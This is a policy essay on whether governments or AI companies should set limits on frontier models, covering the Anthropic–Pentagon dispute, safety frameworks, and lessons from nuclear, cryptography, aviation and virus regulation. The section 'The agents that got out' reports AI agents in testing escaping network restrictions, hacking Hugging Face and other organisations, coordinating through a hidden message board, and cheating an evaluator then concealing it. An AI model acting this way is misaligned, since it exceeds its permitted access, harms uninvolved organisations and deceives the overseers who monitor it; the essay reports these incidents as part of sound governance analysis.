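How a country fights and how far it watches its own people are political questions. Voters can remove a president or members of Congress, but not Amodei. Civilian control keeps such choices from generals, and there is even less reason to leave them to a contractor. The department's demand also covered only lawful uses, so Congress could forbid autonomous weapons or bulk surveillance at any time, and the ban would then apply under every supplier's contract.

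Military operations add a practical reason not to let companies set the terms. In an invented example, 60 crewed attack boats will reach a ship in five minutes, and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each shot. She can approve only 20 shots before the boats arrive. If the contract forbids the system to fire on the other boats by itself, the ship's crew may die because of a clause that a company wrote in peacetime. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the technology will do. The problem would grow with several suppliers, since officers would need to remember each one's exclusions.

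However, "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The executive branch interprets the law for itself when it plans secret operations, and voters cannot judge uses they never hear about. Surveillance law is also based on the assumption that watching people takes a lot of work. American agencies already buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. A model could combine these records with purchases and social media posts to profile millions of people, whereas a person could study a few hundred records. Each step might be lawful even if Congress never considered the result.

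Elected officials have the right to decide how the country fights, but that does not entitle them to every company's product on their own terms. Congress can create such a right within constitutional limits, and the Defense Production Act may already do so in some cases. Until the government uses that power and a court upholds it, the department's democratic mandate justifies buying from another company, but not telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

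### The case for the maker's limits

Anthropic's best argument, which Amodei made to Michael on 15 January, is that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military operations. Aircraft makers likewise set limits on speed and load, and air forces normally respect them.

Small error rates matter at military scale. If a model misidentified one target in 200, and a force relied on it for 4,000 identifications a month, it would make 20 mistakes a month. A human check that caught nine in ten would reduce that to two. A company that expects such errors has good reason to insist on the check, and it does not have to sell its model for a use in which it expects the model to kill the wrong people. The former officials add that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department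 dislikes could lead to a designation.

But knowing that a product is unreliable mainly justifies a warning. The department tests models before it deploys them, and it knows far more than Anthropic about its missions and the alternatives. Using a model that makes 20 mistakes could still be right if tired soldiers would make 50 on the same task. The argument also weakens as models improve, so it is a better argument for a limit that the parties review regularly than for a permanent one.

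Concern about Claude's reliability barely supports excluding mass surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than a user intended, but a model that worked perfectly would be an even more powerful tool for watching them. The exclusion rests mostly on a political judgement, which Amodei made openly when he called for firm limits on abuses of AI by democracies. Many voters may share that judgement, but they did not elect him to make it. His company also gains commercially from a reputation for caution, and it chose where to draw the line, since it permitted offensive cyber operations.

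Such a limit amounts to a veto only if the government cannot get the capability elsewhere. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, yet he had told its executives three days earlier that he had many other suppliers. If he did, Anthropic's refusal could not prevent any operation, and the department quickly found a replacement in OpenAI. But if a single developer had a capability that nobody else could match, its contract terms would limit what the country could do. The government would then have a much better case for compelling a sale, preferably under a statute that sets a fair price and lets the developer state its safety objections. The government can make that situation less likely by buying from several developers rather than excluding one of the few leading ones.

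## What companies decide for themselves

For most models, the developer alone decides whether the risk of harming people is acceptable. The people at risk cannot switch to another supplier, as a dissatisfied customer like the Department of Defense can. Anthropic published the first set of rules for these decisions in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on.

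### How a developer reaches a decision

The two leading frameworks, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), both start from capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company expects to need stronger safeguards. The latest version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes how OpenAI divides the work between advisers and managers, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* covers the framework's clause on competitors.

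| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that could sabotage sensitive work, one for automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in three areas, including biology and hacking |
| Safeguards | Set protections against weapons risks; for more advanced models, mainly a reasoned case about the remaining risk | At High, before deployment; at Critical, during development too |
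| Final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, after advice from a Safety Advisory Group |
| If rivals are less careful | No promise to delay | May adjust its own safeguards |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, although none of the company's four thresholds concerns hacking. OpenAI has a hacking threshold, and on 1 September it placed its Astra model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The label did not rule out a release, but it required stronger safeguards.

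Anthropic's hardest threshold to apply concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. If more computing and better algorithms normally made training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, making training 81 times as effective. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere and the overall pace stays the same.

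In November, outsiders got a rare look at how the company applies this test. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that this is compatible with the company's statement a day earlier that its newest model had probably not crossed it. The difference may matter because a finding about future models does not clearly trigger the company's duty to get an outside review. Anthropic's policy requires one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, asks for it, or if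 a report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They inform the board and the trust afterwards. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

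OpenAI has held its safety reviews earlier since the summer. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research in isolated environments, use by employees and release to outsiders), with a review before a model moves to the next stage. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each Risk Report in full, while the published copy omits trade secrets and dangerous details. METR saw much more than the public, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason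 concerns the public interest, but readers cannot tell how much of the text was removed for that reason.

Anthropic and OpenAI can change their safety rules easily, without the agreement of anyone outside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. One strengthened oversight by giving the trust its power to demand an outside review. Another reduced the number of employees who see the full reports. In 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

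Companies also judge their own breaches. In a review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic elicitation techniques out of others. The company concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Its reason, that rushing makes tests worse, is sensible, and few companies would have volunteered that they had made these mistakes. But a company that finds a rule inconvenient should not be the only one to decide whether the rule was too strict.

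Some of these promises are harder to abandon, because state and European laws now require certain disclosures. The companies describe these legal duties in separate documents, so they can change their voluntary promises without changing their legal commitments. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its legal duties, and said its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

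### The case for leaving it to the builders

The argument for letting developers decide is that they know more about their models, can act sooner and have more to lose than officials, so they will make better decisions. A company's engineers have worked with a model for months before anyone else sees it, and they hold the records of its training. The company can act on a warning at once by stopping a training run or changing a filter, whereas an agency has to find a legal power and write an order. The company also loses customers and staff and faces lawsuits when it makes mistakes.

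Even if all of that is true, the conclusion follows only if the company will act on what it knows when doing so costs it money. Anthropic and OpenAI each did so at least once in 2026.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, although no law required it to and its own policy set no threshold for the danger the model posed. Through Project Glasswing, it gave defenders about two months with its Mythos models before it released Fable 5 to the public. It gave up sales during that time and paid for part of the repair work. An agency without early access would not have known there was a release to delay. However, Just Security mentions reports from within weeks of the announcement that unauthorised users had got into Mythos and other Anthropic models. It also asks what will happen if the next model of this kind comes from a company whose leaders prefer a quick, broad launch. Anthropic's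 decision is good evidence about the company at that time, but much weaker evidence about developers in general.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assignments, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI said in November that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI, too, acted on test results that outsiders did not have. But it acted about two months after a public failure, when it had strong reasons to avoid another, so it is unclear whether it would have made the same choice without that failure.

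Both companies also slowed their research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and estimates that new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. This supports the delay, but it also means that Anthropic had been building frontier models on systems with thousands of unfixed security issues.

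### The agents that got out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising the findings of a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, report that between May and July agents at OpenAI got past network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI rebuilt a service the agents had been using and wiped the message board they had set up on it, but the agents made a new one within days of the tests restarting.

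The incident weakens the claim that the builder knows best. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI owned the models, the computers and the records, but did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report on the incident. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools.

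Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and entered the working systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the faulty tests to April, about three months before the company disclosed them. With only four cases in 141,000 records, reading a small sample would probably have missed them. Only Anthropic could have made this search, which supports the builders' claim to special knowledge, but it did so because a competitor had been embarrassed.

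A company's engineers may also disagree with the executives who sign. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that tests whether safety methods hold up, stayed, but he put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system under control. If the right to decide came from understanding the models, it would be unclear why the chief executive should hold that right rather than people like Coxon and Hubinger.

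Once a company has noticed a problem, it can act faster than any outside agency. When another model got limited internet access during training on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of a command. In the earlier case, such a control would not have helped during the two months before staff understood what the unauthorised traffic meant.

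The claim about costs is the weakest of the three. Hugging Face and the organisations that Claude models entered had not agreed to any of the tests, yet they had to deal with the intrusions. Such incidents also hurt the developer, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth 100 can earn 5 from a release that has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Society should expect to lose 10, which is more than the release earns, but the company should expect to lose at most 1, so the release is still good for its owners. The worse the possible disaster, the less a company can rely on its own expected losses to judge whether to take the risk.

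### Competition and the promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise with two conditional ones. It will delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that crosses the automated research threshold, but only while it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if all its close competitors can show strong safeguards and it has not matched them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to skimp on safety is greatest, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then.

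The company's reason is that the danger depends on every developer, so a careful one that stops may leave AI development to others. It acknowledges in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's models carry a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carry 1%. If the careful developer pauses, the total risk falls from about 1.2% to 1%. The pause makes the world less safe only if the rival's risk then rises above 1.2%, because it gains customers and researchers or takes more chances. That could happen, but a company that profits from continuing is poorly placed to predict whether it will.

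The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had pushed for the change for about a year and believed that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. His account makes it unlikely that the company suddenly gave in to investors. But the conflict of interest remains, because people who sincerely believe that the world needs their company at the frontier will also find reasons to stay there.

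The financial pressure against a long pause is large. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. In November the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq. During a long pause it would still have to pay its bills and would face shareholders who expected growth. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though he recommended 60 to 90 days. He said the company might lengthen its wait over time and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. But Anthropic evidently thinks it can follow only part of its own advice while others are not following it.

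Competition can also push standards up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. The spread of safety frameworks to 11 other developers fits this account. But looser rules can spread the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its safeguards to a rival's, and ten months later Anthropic made its own promises conditional. If every developer may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful developer has the most influence over the rest.

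### When companies ask for rules

Neither company now claims that builders should decide alone. On 2 June, the day Trump signed Order 14409, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that elected governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should determine the pace of AI development. It added that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate, which suggests that builders don't know everything relevant. OpenAI wants Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a launch, so the company would still decide whether to release its model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

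Amodei went further a week later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory, government-enforced tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction.

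Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which the companies that a law is meant to restrain shape it to suit themselves. One version of the charge is that big developers want rules so expensive that smaller ones cannot comply. But OpenAI would limit compulsory evaluation to the most capable systems and warns against "locking today's industry structure into law", and Anthropic asks regulators in its policy to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A start-up that reached the frontier would still face the full cost of complying, and with far fewer lawyers, but few start-ups can afford to train such a model.

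The other version is that developers want a mild federal law because it would displace stricter state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi doubts that a leaked bill Anthropic drafted for Congress would be better than no law, given how much state law it would override. He also discusses complaints by another critic, Nathan Calvin, who thought the draft would stop states from blocking dangerous models and set a very high bar for federal officials to do so. Anthropic's public position is narrower, since its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that federal law should override state law only on the specific safety matters it covers. Amodei opposed broad pre-emption again in November, as thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

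Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including the delay of Mythos, its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and its dispute with the Department of Defense. Thezvi accepts that the costs were real, but thinks other considerations forced the decision in several cases. The list shows that Anthropic sometimes puts its principles ahead of its revenue, but not that a particular bill is well drafted.

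The content of a proposal is better evidence of capture than its sponsor's motives. A rule deserves suspicion if it would never have stopped the company from doing what it wanted. OpenAI's plan would add scrutiny and some delay but leave every release decision to the company. A power to block releases could seriously harm Anthropic if used against it, so asking for one is hard to explain by self-interest alone. The leaked draft makes Anthropic's record less clear, because a power that officials could almost never use would pose little risk to the company. The charge of capture is weaker on state law for now, since the disclosure laws in California and New York do not let regulators halt a release either. It would matter much more if a state tried to pass a law that gave regulators that power.

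### The White House Accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the signatories agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Amodei says the accord also encourages steps similar to his earlier proposal for outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. A signatory that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, but releasing a model over its auditor's objections would not be an offence, and the accord gives no agency the legal power to stop the release.

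The accord could still improve on the arrangement before July, when OpenAI checked its own test environments and missed the intrusions. An outside auditor might have asked why the monitoring did not cover every run. How much auditors achieve will depend on what they measure and who can dismiss them. OpenAI's June blueprint called for audits based on common standards. Without such standards, each auditor can only compare a company's conduct with rules that the company wrote and can change. A developer that promises little will then pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

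## How authority was divided over nuclear energy, cryptography, aviation and virus research

Congress and federal agencies had to share decisions about dangerous technology with scientists and manufacturers long before frontier AI existed. For nuclear energy, cryptography, aviation and virus research, there are good records of who held the secrets, who had the technical skill, who made the decisions and what resulted. None of these fields closely resembles frontier AI, so an arrangement that worked in one of them may have depended on something that AI lacks.

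### Nuclear energy

At the end of the Second World War, the US Army held the secrets of the atomic bomb and ran the plants that made it, and its contractors employed most of the scientists. Congress transferred this whole system to civilians in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and required it to consult a Military Liaison Committee drawn from the War and Navy departments. The armed forces could not veto the commission's plans, but if the committee objected, the secretary of either department could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final.

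An early version of the bill would have released nuclear information as freely as government policy allowed, according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress replaced that section with the rule that makes such information secret from its creation. The 1954 act's definition of Restricted Data, reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), covers producing nuclear material and using it to generate energy, as well as weapons. An engineer working on a civilian power station could therefore create secret information without intending to.

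Congress also decided who could lift the secrecy. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* required the commission to keep reviewing Restricted Data and to release whatever it could without undue risk. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the commission and the Department of Defense had to agree on release, and the president decided if they could not. A provision in the *2010 US Code* required the commission and the Director of Central Intelligence to decide jointly which data on foreign nuclear programmes to move into the ordinary classification system for intelligence work, because the commission understood the physics and the director knew what his agencies needed.

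Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all fissile material. The 1954 act let companies build and run reactors under licence, and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping it safe. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems in large reactors would work as its rules assumed. Critics accused the commission of playing down those doubts to protect the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished it and assigned safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

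Secrecy often failed to protect nuclear weapon designs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the wartime programme, gave details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a near copy in 1949. Thirty years later the US government obtained an injunction to stop publication of an article in *The Progressive*, a magazine whose reporter had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after six months, when a newspaper printed similar material. The difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium has done more than secrecy to limit the spread of bombs. A design is useless without one of these materials, which take large plants to make and which inspectors can measure.

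A trained AI model needs no such ingredient. If its weights took up a terabyte, a thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy them in a little over two hours. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but they limit training more than use, because running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Another difference is that private companies pay for frontier models, whereas the government paid for nearly all early nuclear research and already held the results when Congress divided the authority. A similar law for AI would therefore first have to take knowledge from its owners.

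### Cryptography

At the start of the 1970s, the NSA held the government's code-breaking secrets and most of the country's expertise in cryptography. It lost its near-monopoly on that expertise when researchers at Stanford and MIT developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts the conflict that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, giving only his home address, wrote to warn an engineering society that papers at its upcoming conference might break arms export law. The society went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers to ensure that their universities would back them legally. The NSA's director later denied any attempt at suppression, citing a Senate committee's finding that the man had acted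 on his own, which the researchers could not have known when the letter arrived.

When George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order that he could be imprisoned for two years for violating. The order gave no reason, end date or route of appeal, and the office withdrew it after protests. The National Science Foundation, which funded academic research, agreed to show the NSA grant proposals on cryptography but said it would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding.

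In 1980 a nine-member study group, which included Davida and the NSA's general counsel, began looking for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review of papers, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would explain its objections as far as it could, and a dissatisfied author could go to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser. Authors could still publish whatever they liked. Davida dissented, fearing that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

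By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It objected to two and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction, but it still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, calls the voluntary system a failure. Even if the system worked, it did so under unusual conditions. Wallerstein points out that the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA had the technical competence to judge them.

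The NSA's secret advice was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and outsiders could not tell which. In the 1970s it advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for banks and civilian agencies, and critics suspected sabotage. After an inquiry, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* called on Congress to clarify the government's role in public cryptography. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new attack and found that the cipher resisted it unusually well, because its designers had known of the attack and kept quiet. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. Finding a key eight bits longer would have taken the same machine 256 times as long, or about 20 months.

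The next dispute was about police access to encrypted calls. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced "a voluntary program" for secure telephones (ACM panel, 1994). The Clipper chip would encrypt calls with an NSA cipher, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, to be combined when police had legal authority to listen. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip while blocking police access. The chip used a 16-bit code to check that police access was in place. Such a code has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try forgeries until one passed. Few private customers wanted the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

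Export controls on encryption lasted longer. Until 1996 the State Department licensed exports of most strong encryption as munitions. President Clinton then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, but exporters still needed licences and the security agencies still had a say in them. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, had already sued for the right to publish its source code. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him in *Bernstein v. United States*, holding that the rules restrained speech in advance and gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no court review. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case but never issued a replacement, because the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. Companies could then sell most encryption products abroad after a single technical review, and anyone could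 post source code online after notifying the government.

Frontier AI has some of the features that made cryptography hard to control. Private experts have the skill, anyone can copy the product once it is public, and the NSA wants to exploit some of the same weaknesses that others want to repair. But a good cipher mainly protects the person who uses it, whereas a model can carry out an attack for someone who has little skill. The end of encryption controls is therefore weak evidence that controls on AI models would be equally pointless. The people in charge are also easier to find, because a frontier model needs a data centre, while a mathematician could invent a cipher at home. The government therefore faces a small group of producers again, as it did in 1981. However, the NSA objected to only about one cryptography paper in 23, and every new frontier model may raise a serious question.

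### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before airlines can fly it in the United States, so it has a power over new designs that CAISI lacks over AI models. Because the FAA has too few engineers to do all the checking, Congress lets it appoint the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf while they remain on the manufacturer's payroll. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the 737 MAX.

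Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty reading from one sensor set off MCAS, new software that pushed the nose down. Four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. Another raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about faulty sensor data and MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not tell the FAA either. In many of these cases, no rule required the employees to do so. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft, and within hours asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until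 after the first crash.

The official inquiries disagree about how much of this to blame on delegation. The House report, written by Democratic staff, says that excessive delegation eroded the FAA's oversight, though Republicans on the committee called the report partisan (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*). A panel from nine foreign aviation authorities, the FAA and NASA said that with adequate FAA involvement "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety" (AVweb, *Review Panel*), but found that the FAA's involvement had been limited. According to *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (Polek, 2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the agency had assigned too few specialists. The Department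 of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough.

The number of delegated tasks is probably the least important of these findings. Aviation authorities around the world delegate such work, the FAA has done so for more than 50 years, and American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The bigger problem was that the FAA kept the formal right to decide while information stopped reaching it. Pressure on the delegated employees made this worse, and 39% of those who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey said they had felt undue pressure. FAA managers had also sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The FAA's penalties were small. In a 2015 settlement over earlier violations, Boeing paid $12 million, about 0.015% of its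 gross profits for the years in which most of the violations occurred.

AI developers resemble Boeing. There are few of them, they know far more about their products than any inspector does, and they are racing competitors, as Boeing was racing Airbus. They also keep changing their products after someone has examined them. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the rules for changed aircraft addressed single changes adequately but not their combined effects. An evaluator who tests one checkpoint of a model and hears nothing about the next has a similar problem.

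But airworthiness rules draw on decades of accidents, and the MAX took nearly five years to certify. Evaluators of frontier models have neither the accident record nor the time, and they also have to consider people who will deliberately misuse the product. The panel warned that as aircraft become more complex, meeting every regulation does not necessarily make them safe. That risk is greater for AI, where standards barely exist. Aviation authorities can also ground an aircraft, as China, the European Union and Canada did with the MAX before the United States, but no foreign government can shut down a model that runs in California.

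### Virus research

In the autumn of 2011, journals were reviewing two papers that described how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam wrote one, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin wrote the other. The scientists had both the expertise and the dangerous details. The US government had funded the work, but it had only an advisory committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to assess the papers. The journals would decide whether to publish them.

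The board first advised leaving out the details that would let someone recreate the virus. Selected scientists would have received the full text, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. But nobody had a workable, lawful way to share the details only with those scientists. The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, after the researchers had revised their papers. Its members questioned the researchers and received unpublished data on the spread of the virus and a classified security briefing. They then unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections.

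NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives each side's reasons. The majority thought that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help an attacker in the near future. They also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that American censorship would damage international cooperation on influenza. The minority thought that Fouchier's modified virus appeared to be as dangerous as the original, and that the benefits would be slow to arrive. All 18 members had read the same papers and heard the same briefings, but a third still disagreed with the rest about what the virus could do. Pooling secrets and expertise improves a decision, but the body making it still needs a rule for settling disagreements.

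Nobody in Washington could order the outcome. The board advised the director of the National Institutes of Health and the health secretary, who accepted its advice on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing. Both papers appeared within about two months.

The board's main complaint was about timing. It had long argued that officials should look for dangerous research before anyone did the experiments. The day before the board's reversal, the government adopted a policy of reviewing the research it funds on 15 pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. That policy relied on the government's role as funder, which it does not have at Anthropic or OpenAI.

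A model's published weights are as hard to recall as a published paper. But a reader of the paper still needs a virus, a laboratory and considerable skill, whereas a model can supply much of the skill needed to attack a computer network. Access is easier to control for AI than for a paper, because a developer can keep a model on its own servers and let selected hospitals and banks use it without handing over the weights. This is close to the mechanism the board wanted and could not find.

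### Which lessons apply to AI models

The four fields differ from frontier AI, and from each other, in the features that most affect control.

| Field | Who can produce it | How easily it spreads | Speed of change | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A few states | Designs leak, but bombs are hard to build | Slow | Uranium or plutonium |
| Cryptography | Anyone with the mathematical skill | Instantly, once published | Years | Almost none |
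| Airliners | A few manufacturers | Hardly at all | Years for each design | Factories and the aircraft themselves |
| Modified viruses | Specialist laboratories | Papers easily, working viruses less so | Months to years | Live samples and equipment |
| Frontier models | A few companies | Instantly, if someone publishes or steals the weights | Months | Chips, mainly for training |

Because of these differences, none of these arrangements can be copied whole for AI. Classifying AI research as soon as it is created would repeat the least successful part of nuclear policy, and AI has no equivalent of the scarce nuclear material that made up for that weakness. FAA-style certification would need settled standards, which nobody has for models that change every few months.

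Conflicts of interest can arise with any technology. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it inspected, and FAA managers sided with the manufacturer against their own engineers. The NSA has its own interest in how AI models are judged, and the Commerce Department promotes AI exports while it licenses them. Separating such roles is difficult because the new decision-maker has to find its own experts, and people who can test frontier models are much scarcer than nuclear engineers were in 1974. But Congress could at least avoid giving the final decision to the agency that gains most from a particular answer.

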